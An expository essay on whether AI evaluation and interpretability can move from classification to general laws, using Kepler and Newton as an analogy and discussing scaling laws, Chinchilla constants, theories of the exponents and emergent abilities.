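# Whether AI evaluation and interpretability can move from classification to general laws

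## What separates a classification from a general law

AI evaluation measures what AI systems can do. Interpretability researchers study how the systems do it, and try to work out which internal parts produce which behaviour. Both fields have done a lot of classification. Evaluators have listed abilities and created tests for each. Interpretability researchers have compiled dictionaries of the concepts a system represents and diagrams of the parts that carry out particular computations. Neither field has many general laws like those of physics, which relate one quantity to another and hold for cases nobody has examined yet.

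A classification covers only the systems already studied. When a developer trains a new one, evaluators rerun their tests and interpretability researchers redo much of their analysis. The old results give limited help to anyone who has to decide beforehand whether the new system will be safe or worth its cost. A general law would let that person predict something about the new system. Whether the two fields can find such laws is an open question, and part of the difficulty is deciding what would count as one.

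### What evaluators measure and what interpretability researchers take apart

Most of this work now concerns language models, the technology behind chatbots. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions to trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes the model from the system around it, meaning the software that picks a token from those probabilities, runs the model again, and perhaps connects it to a calculator or a search engine. Evaluators usually test systems, while interpretability researchers usually explain models, so the two fields study slightly different objects.

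Nobody writes the rules by which a model makes its predictions. Developers start with random parameters and feed the network text. At each position the model gives some probability p to the token that in fact comes next, and its error there is −ln p. If p was one half, the error is 0.69; if p was one in a hundred, it is 4.6. The average of this error over N tokens is the loss:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token | all the tokens before it)

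A lower loss L is better. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power L. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and developers repeat this step many times. After this stage, called pretraining, they train the model further to follow instructions and give the kinds of answers that human raters prefer.

People want a model that can translate a contract or fix a program, not just one with low loss, so evaluators test for these abilities with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, or items, with a rule for scoring the answers. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) treats benchmarks as proxies. Because no one can test a model on everything users will ask of it, a sample has to represent the rest. A benchmark misleads if its answers were in the model's training data, or if the model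 learned a shortcut. For example, Nguyen describes an image classifier that recognises cows far more readily on grass than on a beach. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability its makers meant it to measure.

Interpretability researchers look inside the network instead. As a network processes an input, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. A neuron is a single unit of the network that outputs one of these numbers. Researchers can read every activation exactly and change any of them, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain, but they can explain very little from the raw numbers alone. So they look for features, which are properties of the input or of the computation that the network represents internally, such as a text being in French. Features seldom correspond to single neurons. Researchers also look for circuits, which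 are sets of connected components that together carry out a computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, because researchers have to posit both to explain what they observe.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria from earlier philosophical work for deciding when a pattern of activations represents a property. First, the pattern must carry information about the property, so that a probe (a small auxiliary program) can read the property off. Second, the model must use that information, so that removing it makes performance worse. Third, the pattern must be able to misrepresent. For example, a researcher who plants the "French" pattern while the model reads English should be able to make the model treat the text as French. A successful probe meets only the first criterion, so a dictionary of features that rests on probes may list things the model never uses.

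### Brahe, Kepler and Newton

Planetary astronomy took about a century to move from records to an explained law. In the late sixteenth century, Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets with great precision. His records had the same limitation as a taxonomy, although they were not strictly one, since they did not sort things into kinds. They showed where Mars had been on the nights he observed it, but did not directly show where it would be on later nights.

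Johannes Kepler worked from those observations and published three rules between 1609 and 1621. Each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. The line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The square of the planet's period, T, is proportional to the cube of its mean distance from the Sun, a. Kepler's own figures fit the last rule closely, even though Saturn takes more than 120 times as long as Mercury to orbit the Sun. They put a³/T² at 7.64 for Mercury, 7.50 for the Earth and 7.43 for Saturn, in millionths of a cubic astronomical unit per day squared (an astronomical unit is the Earth's distance from the Sun).

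That is an empirical regularity, a measured pattern that holds over some range whether or not anyone can explain it. Kepler's explanation, that magnetic fibrils from the Sun pulled the planets along, was wrong. But his rule holds even for Uranus, which astronomers identified as a planet only in 1781. Uranus lies 19.19 times as far from the Sun as the Earth does. Kepler's rule gives it a period of 84.1 years, and the measured value is 84.0.

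Contrary to the usual account, Kepler's laws were not yet established when Newton explained them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*. Newton knew seven ways of calculating planetary orbits, all about equally accurate, and even Kepler's could misplace a planet by a quarter of the Moon's width. All seven used the ellipse, mainly because Kepler had successfully predicted that Mercury would cross the face of the Sun in 1631. Several replaced his equal-areas rule with another construction without losing accuracy. Even the ellipse was hard to distinguish from similar curves, since the orbit of Mars is only 0.4 percent narrower than it is long. Astronomers were arguing about which formula to prefer, much as researchers do when several curves fit the same data.

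Newton changed the argument by deriving the rules from an assumption about force. For a circular orbit the reasoning is short. Christiaan Huygens had shown that the force holding a body in a circle of radius r is proportional to r/T². Kepler's third rule makes T² proportional to r³. Put the two together and the force is proportional to 1/r². Newton then went in the other direction, and showed that a body under an inverse-square force must move in an ellipse, or in a parabola or hyperbola if it is fast enough. In modern notation, and again for a circle, setting the acceleration due to gravity, GM/r², equal to the acceleration of circular motion, 4π²r/T², gives

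T² = (4π²/GM) r³

where G is a constant of nature and M is the mass of the central body. Kepler had noticed that the moons of Jupiter obey the same rule as the planets. The formula accounts for that, and for the different constant of proportionality, since Jupiter's mass takes the place of the Sun's. Newton could also see where Kepler's rules had to fail. The planets pull on one another, so none of them follows an exact ellipse or traces the same path twice.

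### Four tests

For comparing AI with older sciences, a law is a general statement that relates quantities and supports predictions about cases not yet observed, within a stated range. Four tests help to judge a candidate law, and the astronomers' work shows why one test is not enough.

*Scope* is the number and variety of systems the statement covers. Brahe's tables covered the observed positions. Kepler's rules covered six planets and the moons of Jupiter, but fit the Earth's Moon less well. Newton's law of gravity covers anything with mass.

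A statement meets the *prediction* criterion if somebody used it to predict a result before anyone had observed it. Kepler's prediction of a transit of Mercury qualifies. Matching positions already on record is much weaker evidence, because seven methods did that about equally well. A single failure does not always disqualify a theory. Newton's at first gave half the observed drift in the Moon's orbit, and mathematicians resolved the discrepancy only in the mid-eighteenth century.

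*Stability* means that a rule still holds when the model or method changes. In astronomy, that meant a different planet or a different method of calculation. Kepler's third rule held from planet to planet. The equal-areas rule looked less secure before Newton, because an astronomer using another method would have reported a different rule and been about as accurate.

The last test, *explanation*, is whether the statement follows from a deeper theory. Kepler's third rule went unexplained for 65 years. Newton's law went unexplained for longer, since Newton offered no mechanism for gravity, until Einstein showed that the inverse-square law is a limiting case of general relativity. So a statement always passes this test relative to some further theory, which may itself lack an explanation.

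### Whether a mature science needs laws

Philosophers disagree about how important laws should be in explanation. Carl Hempel shaped the debate with an account, published with Paul Oppenheim in 1948, that holds that to explain something is to derive it from a law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* says that the explanation must be a valid argument from true premises, at least one of which is a law the argument needs. For example, Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the Sun, and their present positions and velocities together entail where Mars will be next year. An entry in a bird guidebook can be right in every detail without explaining anything about the bird. By this standard, much of AI evaluation and interpretability also provides descriptions rather than explanations.

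Hempel needed a way to distinguish laws from statements that just happen to be true. He gave the example that all gases expand when heated at constant pressure, which is a law, and the example that every member of the Greensbury school board in 1964 was bald, which is at best a coincidence. He never found a satisfactory criterion, and no later proposal has won general agreement. The same problem arises in AI, because a pattern found in every language model of a given year might hold only because the companies all used similar data and designs.

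A further problem is that the most useful generalisations in biology and economics have exceptions. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, responded by dropping the demand for laws. For Woodward, a generalisation relating two quantities explains if it would continue to hold under an intervention, in which someone changes one quantity from outside in a way that could affect the other only through the first. A barometer's reading reliably falls before storms, but if someone sets the dial at random and nails it in place, the link disappears, because air pressure was causing both. Scores on two benchmarks may likewise rise together across models only because both depend on the computing power spent on training. An evaluator could check by training one model specifically on the first benchmark and seeing whether its score on the second changes.

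This kind of stability, which Woodward calls invariance, comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) contrasts Hooke's law, that a spring pulls back in proportion to its stretch, with Newton's law of gravity. Hooke's law holds until the spring overstretches, while Newton's holds over a far wider range. Both can explain, but only Newton's looks like a law of nature. Woodward's *Laws* (2018) defines laws as generalisations that stay stable under various sorts of change. On this definition, the difference between a law and a mere regularity depends on how much change the pattern survives.

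Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, moved further from Hempel. They found that neurobiologists and molecular biologists explain things by describing mechanisms, which they defined as entities and activities organised to produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. For example, a nerve cell releases molecules, which diffuse across a gap, bind to receptors on the next cell and change its voltage. Describing those steps without gaps explains how the signal passes. They argued that universal laws have few if any uses in these fields. Ohm's law describes part of what happens when a nerve cell signals, but no law covers how proteins bind to DNA. Biologists can still say what would happen if one DNA base were different, because the mechanism always or nearly always works in the same way under the same conditions.

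Critics have objected that some biological explanations do not take this form, and that more detail does not always make an explanation better. A case from physics also challenges the idea that every explanation needs a mechanism. Magnets and fluids are made of very different materials, yet they behave alike near their critical points, the conditions at which one phase of matter gives way to another. Physicists explain this similarity by showing that most of the microscopic detail does not affect the behaviour. If something similar is true of neural networks, a law could hold across models with very different inner workings.

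*Scientific understanding across disciplines* (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) compared nine sciences and found that their standards of understanding vary. Theoretical physicists most value the prediction of new phenomena. Astrophysicists, who cannot repeat a star's evolution, often consider a signal understood once they can trace its causes, for instance in a simulation. A field may therefore mature without laws like those of physics, and interpretability, which its practitioners often compare to biology, could be such a field.

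### Standards that researchers have proposed for AI

Ayonrinde and Jaburi favor explanation by mechanism. They define mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that tries to reverse-engineer networks, by four conditions on its explanations. An explanation must be model-level, meaning it concerns the network itself rather than the system around it; ontic, meaning it refers to things really present in the network rather than convenient fictions; causal-mechanistic, meaning it runs step by step from input to output; and falsifiable. They contrast such explanations with those that appeal to general laws.

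They call an explanation *explanatorily faithful*, over some set of inputs, to the extent that the activations it implies at each layer closely match the model's own. Matching outputs is not enough. If one program adds numbers by carrying digits and another looks up the answers in a table, a correct account of the first is a false account of the second, even if both always give the same sums. This standard is demanding, but it doesn't address how widely an explanation must apply. Researchers could meet it completely for one network on one kind of input, and repeat this for a thousand such cases, without learning anything general about networks.

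Two papers from 2026 also call for generality. Nguyen sets three standards: reproducibility, predictability and explainability. AI research does fairly well on reproducibility because anyone can copy code and data, although the method judged best often changes when researchers vary the experimental settings. It does less well on predictability. Most findings come from exploration rather than from confirming a prediction, and the regularities tend to hold only in closely related settings. Gravity, by contrast, accounts for both a stone's fall and the Moon's orbit. Nguyen allows a few exceptions, including scaling laws, which relate loss to a model's size, its data or the computing power used to train it. Researchers have also used the mathematics of infinitely wide networks, another exception, to predict how the best training settings change as a model grows.

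The other paper, *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), takes its criteria for a good theory from the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn: accurate predictions, consistency with itself and with other theories, scope, simplicity, and fruitfulness in opening new research. It concludes that judging most AI research by these criteria makes little sense, because most of it doesn't aim to produce such theories. Its model of a prediction comes from biology. In 1862 Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar with a nectar spur nearly 30 centimetres long, and reasoned that a moth with a tongue of matching length must exist. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later.

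Biderman and colleagues think researchers have been wrong to study finished models instead of training, because an account of training could apply to every model that the process produces. They propose to measure progress by whether researchers can predict a property of a model from its training setup, then intervene when a training run is going wrong, and eventually design training to yield the properties they want. But they warn that someone can fit a curve to past runs and predict the next one well without knowing what drives it. Kepler's laws similarly described how planets move without explaining why.

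Whether AI researchers can get from there to Newton's position is disputed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi base their hope on a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that humans can understand the algorithms a network has learned when it learns to generalise. Nguyen is less sure, because a network's computation may have no short description that a person could follow. Researchers might then have to relax what they expect of an explanation. A law that only predicts does not depend on the outcome of this dispute.

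## Scaling laws for prediction error

The strongest candidate for a purely predictive law is the relationship between a language model's scale and its loss, a measure of prediction error. When developers enlarge a model or train it on more text, its loss falls along a smooth curve. Researchers can fit that curve to small, cheap models and extend it to expensive ones. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, counts these scaling laws among the most critical findings in deep learning and says their main use is deciding how to split a computing budget between a bigger model and more data.

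The curve is a power law. If a quantity falls as x^(−a), every doubling of x multiplies it by the same factor, 2^(−a). On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the curve is a straight line with steepness a.

### Bigger models or more text

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained networks on larger and larger portions of datasets for translation, text prediction, speech recognition and image classification. In all four tasks, the error fell as a power of the amount of data. Most of the exponents were between 0.07 and 0.35, whereas the theory of the day predicted 0.5 or 1. Switching to a better network design reduced the error but did not change the exponent.

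Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did the same for language models in much more detail. They found that loss was proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters, so doubling a model's size lowered its loss by about 5 percent when neither data nor training time was a limit. The exponent was −0.095 for data and −0.050 for computing power. Some of the trends held across seven orders of magnitude. The network's shape, such as its depth relative to its width, made little difference.

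Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. With a fixed amount of computing power, a developer can therefore train a bigger model only by using less text. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any extra computing power to make the model bigger. They recommended that a developer with ten times the computing power make the model about 5.5 times bigger and use only 1.8 times as much text. The models of the next two years were accordingly very large. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

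Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that this advice was wrong. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. Three separate analyses of the results suggested that model size and training data should grow in roughly equal proportion, so ten times the computing power calls for about three times as many parameters and three times as much data. They then trained the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much computing power as Gopher had used. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

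Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams fitted the same kind of curve but reached opposite recommendations. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result and traced the disagreement to three details of method. Kaplan and colleagues had not counted the final layer's compute, had raised the learning rate too slowly at the start of training for small models, and had not tuned the training settings to each model's size. Correcting these details gave Hoffmann's balance between model size and training data. The power-law form held under both methods, but the recommendation drawn from it depended on the method.

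### The formula and its constants

Hoffmann and colleagues condensed their results into one formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor, the loss that would remain for an unlimited model with unlimited text, because nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. A/N^α is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss due to limited training text. A and B set how large these penalties are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink. The published estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, that gives

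L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Doubling N shrinks the size penalty from 0.083 to 0.066 and lowers the loss by less than 1 percent, to 1.92, for about twice the compute. Doubling the text instead takes about the same compute and lowers the loss to 1.91. For Gopher, which has four times Chinchilla's parameters but was trained on about a fifth as much text, the formula gives a loss of 1.99.

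If a developer always divides the budget in the best proportion, the loss above the floor falls as C^(−0.154), where C is computing power and 0.154 is αβ/(α + β). Using ten times the computing power removes about 30 percent of this excess loss.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), a curve like this accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of the company's own code. OpenAI's researchers made the forecast shortly after training began, by fitting a power law with a floor to models that had used at most one ten-thousandth as much computing power. Few other findings about neural networks have supported a forecast over so wide a range of computing power.

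The constants are less secure. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the same formula to data points read from a graph in the Hoffmann paper. They got E = 1.817, A = 482.0, B = 2085.4, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. They also found the original margins of error implausibly narrow. That much precision would require more than 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably did fewer than 500.

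| Case | Loss with Hoffmann's constants | Loss with Besiroglu's constants |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Parameters doubled | 1.92 | 1.96 |
| Tokens doubled | 1.91 | 1.96 |
| Parameters and tokens both multiplied by 100 | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The two versions predict errors within a few hundredths of each other for models close to those Hoffmann's team trained, but they diverge when extrapolated. For a model with a hundred times Chinchilla's parameters and training text, the original constants predict an error of 1.75, which is below the minimum possible under the newer constants. Over a limited range, a curve that falls gradually toward a low minimum looks much like one that falls steeply toward a higher minimum, just as an ellipse and rival curves looked similar for the orbit of Mars.

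The choice of constants also affects how to divide a compute budget between model size and training text. For Chinchilla's budget, minimising the formula with the original constants gives a model about half Chinchilla's size, trained on roughly twice as much text, which contradicts the other two analyses in the same paper. The newer constants give about 73 billion parameters, very close to the model DeepMind built, which is a good reason to prefer them. Still, α barely changed between the two fits while β, the data exponent, went from 0.28 to 0.37, so researchers know β to about one digit at best, and only for one kind of training text.

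### Attempts to derive the exponents

A theory of scaling has to explain why the curve is a power law and, harder still, why the exponent has its particular value. One proposal assumes that text lies on something like a surface with d dimensions, so that d numbers are enough to locate any passage. A network with N parameters can divide this surface into about N patches, each with a width proportional to N^(−1/d). If the network approximates the right answer with a linear function in each patch, its error grows as the square of the width. A loss that squares the error grows as the fourth power of the width, so it should fall as N^(−4/d).

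Sharma and Kaplan (2020) derived this rule in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* and confirmed it on artificial tasks whose dimension they could set. The rule is harder to test on language because there is no settled way to measure the dimension of text. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, and Hoffmann's 0.34 implies about 12. Part of that difference arises only because Kaplan's formula has no floor.

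*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead treats predicting text as requiring many separate pieces of knowledge, or skills. It assumes that a few skills come up constantly, most come up rarely, and a network learns the common ones first. If the k-th most common skill comes up with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+α)), then after a network has learned n skills, the loss from the remaining ones is proportional to n^(−α). Because the total loss sums over thousands of skills, it falls smoothly even if the network learns each skill suddenly.

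In this account, a larger network has room for proportionally more skills, but rare skills need disproportionately more text before enough examples turn up. So it predicts, unlike the dimension theory, that the data exponent should be β = α/(1 + α), which is always smaller than α. With Hoffmann's α of 0.34, β should be 0.25, not far from the published 0.28. The theory looked mildly successful on these numbers in 2023, but it looks worse after the refit, where the predicted β is 0.26 and the fitted β is 0.37, which is larger than α.

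Another derivation relies on superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. Features that share neurons interfere, and the average interference is proportional to 1/m in a network of width m. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that loss should therefore fall as roughly 1/m almost regardless of how often each feature occurs, and they found that several families of openly available models come close to this rule. If developers increase depth in proportion to width, N grows as m³, so α should be about one third, which agrees with both sets of constants. The derivation does not predict the data exponent.

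These theories all predict a power law, so finding one does little to decide between them. It also doesn't prove that the data contain a power law. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli et al., 2026) reports power-law scaling in networks trained on random walks over graphs, where the data had no explicit power-law structure. Only the exponents can distinguish the theories, but each theory derives its exponent from a quantity that is hard to measure independently, such as the dimension of text or the frequency of the thousandth skill. Researchers who infer that quantity from the loss curve are fitting the exponent rather than predicting it.

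Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) write in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that no earlier theory could predict the exponents for any modern language model trained on real text. Much of the existing mathematics describes methods with fixed features, whereas a language model learns its features during training. Other work uses invented languages simple enough to analyse. The theory Cagnetta and colleagues propose covers only the effect of data, for networks that are not limited by parameters or computing power, but it has no adjustable constants.

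The idea is that more text lets a model make use of words further back. Tokens that stand n places apart are correlated, and the correlation weakens with distance, as n^(−δ). In a sample of P tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about P^(−1/2). A network can learn from tokens n places back only if the real correlation exceeds this noise, which sets a maximum useful distance:

n* ∝ P^(1/(2δ))

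Knowing more of the preceding text makes the next token easier to predict, with diminishing returns. The remaining uncertainty approaches its floor as n^(−γ). Substituting n* for n gives the scaling law:

L − floor ∝ P^(−γ/(2δ))

For example, if δ were 1, a network would need four times as much text to look twice as far back. With γ = 0.325, looking twice as far back removes about a fifth of the excess loss, so the predicted exponent would be about 0.16.

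Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ as 0.325 in TinyStories, a set of short stories written by language models, and 0.265 in WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. They also measured how correlations decay in the same texts, then trained networks of two common designs from scratch. The predicted slopes closely matched the observed ones, especially for networks that could take in long passages. The theory also implies that learning curves for different context lengths should fall onto a single curve when suitably rescaled, and they did.

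Of the derivations so far, this comes closest to what Newton did for Kepler's rules, because the exponent follows from properties of the text. However, γ can't be estimated by counting word sequences, since almost every long sequence occurs only once. Cagnetta and colleagues instead estimate it from the losses of a well-trained network, so someone must train a good model before the theory can predict how models improve. They also assume that a network quickly masters the text within its useful distance, and they expect shallow networks to violate that assumption. WikiText has about 100 million tokens, roughly one fourteen-thousandth of the number used to train Chinchilla. Nobody has yet used the theory to predict the exponent for training at Chinchilla's scale, on a mixture of web pages, books and code.

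### The acceleration of 2026

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gave outsiders their first extensive view of loss inside a leading company. It reports the loss of OpenAI's models after pretraining, measured on a fixed set of the company's own code that is kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the newest models below 0.8. These figures are not comparable with Chinchilla's 1.94 because both the text and the tokenization are different.

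In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) plotted the losses of the 13 published models by date for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and fitted two straight lines. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

If a company multiplies its computing power by the same factor every year, then under the scaling law, excess loss shrinks by a fixed percentage every year, so the yearly drop gets smaller. A plot of loss over time should therefore flatten. A straight downward line would be better than expected, and a line that bends further downward would be better still.

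Some of the bend may come from the measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer makes longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, and an equally good model gets a higher loss. That could have hidden progress during the flat years, but it could not explain a fall that began in 2026, long after the switch. OpenAI also acknowledges that the test set is small. However, Microsoft ran its MAI-2 base model on the same code with the same tokenizer and got 0.819, close to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the measure at least gives plausible results for another company's model.

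OpenAI credits the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to AI's automation of research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, offers a similar explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out. In gw's view, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, in a model from about March 2026, it gained two years of accumulated improvements at once and could quickly use its idle computing power. The flat stretch before 2026 fits this account. According to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, GPT-4o scored about 0.904, barely better than GPT-4, and the much larger GPT-4.5 got only to 0.876. If gw is right, the steep line reflects a backlog as well as current progress, and extending it into 2027 would be a mistake.

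None of this contradicts Hoffmann's formula, which relates loss to the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) for one training method and one kind of text, and doesn't include the date. To refute it, someone would have to increase N or D while keeping the method fixed, and find a loss that differs from the formula's prediction. OpenAI published neither N nor D, so its results cannot be used for that test.

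Even a rough check is impossible without knowing the floor. Prediction error fell from 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.76 for a model that, according to OpenAI, began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If Hoffmann's exponents carried over to OpenAI's code, the old method would have needed about 19 times GPT-4's computing power to achieve this fall with a floor of 0.50, and about 270 times with a floor of 0.65. A company might manage the smaller increase in a few years by building bigger data centres, but the larger one would almost certainly require better methods.

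Methods improve quickly. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates, one of them a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, of how fast the computing power needed for a given level of performance declines. All three estimates put the halving time at six to eight months. At eight months, the same performance requires an eighth of the computing power after two years. In Hoffmann's formula, such improvements would appear as smaller values of A and B, and perhaps different exponents. The most reasonable reading of the 2026 record is therefore that the law describes progress along a curve, while research moves developers to a lower curve.

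That limits the law's scope, but the law is still useful. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) still recommends using loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Jared Kaplan was the lead author of the 2020 scaling laws and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, which published its own loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. Whether low loss means high ability is a separate question, but to predict loss itself, a developer can train a few small models with a new method, refit the constants and extrapolate. If the slope doesn't change with the method, as Hestness and colleagues found, a few runs may be enough. Only OpenAI can check whether its 2026 methods changed the slope.

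Astronomers likewise had to measure the constant in Kepler's third law separately for each system, until Newton tied it to the mass of the central body. Nobody has found a quantity that similarly determines A and B for an untried training method, so developers have to measure them for each new method.

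## Whether prediction error forecasts specific abilities

A developer who can forecast a model's loss still does not know whether the model will be able to add three-digit numbers or find the bug in a program. Loss is an average over every token in a large body of text, and few of those tokens test any one ability. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model learns to add, raising the probability it gives the right answer from 1 percent to 99 percent. Its loss on those tokens falls by ln 99, or about 4.6, but its average loss falls by less than 0.0005, which is too little to notice on a loss curve.

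Forecasting success on a task from the average loss requires estimating the probability of the right answer, converting that probability into a test score, and accounting for all the training after pretraining. Researchers have found problems at each step.

### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. By that definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability by extrapolating from the scores of small models, because those scores show no trend. In one of their examples, arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero over a wide range of computing power, but the 13-billion-parameter version did far better. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump, but only at 68 billion parameters.

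Many of the examples came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from hundreds of researchers. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the BIG-Bench organisers scored each task for linearity (steady improvement with scale) and for "breakthroughness" (sudden improvement). They noticed that the breakthrough tasks often involved several steps or had brittle scoring rules.

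In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used that observation to argue that the models improve smoothly and the scoring creates the jump. If a task has ten steps that must all be correct, and each step independently succeeds with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p¹⁰.

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
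|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

Going from 50 to 70 percent per step is a large improvement, but it barely changes the score. On a test with 200 items, a model at 50 percent per step would usually get none right, and an evaluator would record the ability as absent. Going from 80 to 95 percent raises the score by 49 points. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) adds that the curve looks more abrupt when researchers have few points on it, and companies train only a few sizes of each model.

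The evidence for this explanation was good. When Schaeffer's team rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens separated its answer from the right one, the improvement became gradual. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities they counted on BIG-Bench appeared under just two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only if the model ranks the correct option first. They also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

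Even so, the jump is real for someone who needs a correct sum or a working program, because that person needs the whole task done correctly. An evaluator also cannot tell from the explanation when success per step will reach 90 percent, or how many steps a task takes for a model that may not solve it the way a person would. Without both numbers, the evaluator can explain a jump afterwards but cannot predict where it will occur.

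Some jumps also remain when the scoring changes. Du and colleagues argue in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that some scores improve smoothly because they measure the wrong thing. One is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. On a test with four options per question and the correct answers spread evenly among them, a model that always puts 100 percent on option A gets an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always puts 25 percent on each option gets 0.75, half the first score, though neither model has learned anything about how the questions relate to the answers. Such a score can therefore improve gradually before a model gains any ability to answer the questions.

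Du's team trained models of several sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, and compared them by loss instead of size. Models with the same loss did about equally well on a task, whatever their size. On some benchmarks, including school mathematics problems, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. The jump remained when the team used continuous scores. The team proposed redefining an emergent ability as one that appears in models with lower loss but not in those with higher loss.

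*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a third position, from Lu and colleagues. They attribute the supposed emergent abilities to a combination of memory, linguistic knowledge and in-context learning (picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt). That would reduce many sudden abilities to one, but researchers would still have to predict when in-context learning appears.

The dispute is partly about words. Schaeffer's team showed that many jumps in ability come from how the tests are scored, though Du's team showed that some probably have another cause. The loss threshold is the more useful idea for forecasting because researchers can apply it without considering model size. But they find a threshold by training a model that crosses it, so they can't use it to predict the first crossing.

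### From probabilities to benchmark scores

Multiple-choice scores are no easier to forecast, even though the tests involve no long chain of steps. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer and colleagues examined five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks to find out why. An evaluator usually scores these tests by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the listed options. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 2 percent and the most tempting wrong one 1 percent, with the rest going to words that are not options. A larger model gives them 20 and 30 percent. The larger model's error on the correct token is much lower, 1.6 instead of 3.9, but it picks the wrong option, so the score on the question drops from one to zero.

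Schaeffer's team followed the calculation from the raw probability of the correct answer to the final score. The raw probability was strongly related to computing power, but each step weakened the relationship. Most of the weakening came from comparing the correct option with a few particular wrong ones, because the wrong options' probabilities also change with scale, and a curve fitted to the correct answer contains no information about them. This agrees with Du's criticism of smooth scores, although the two teams started from opposite sides of the argument about emergence. On multiple-choice tests, the quantity that scales smoothly is often not the one that measures whether the model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

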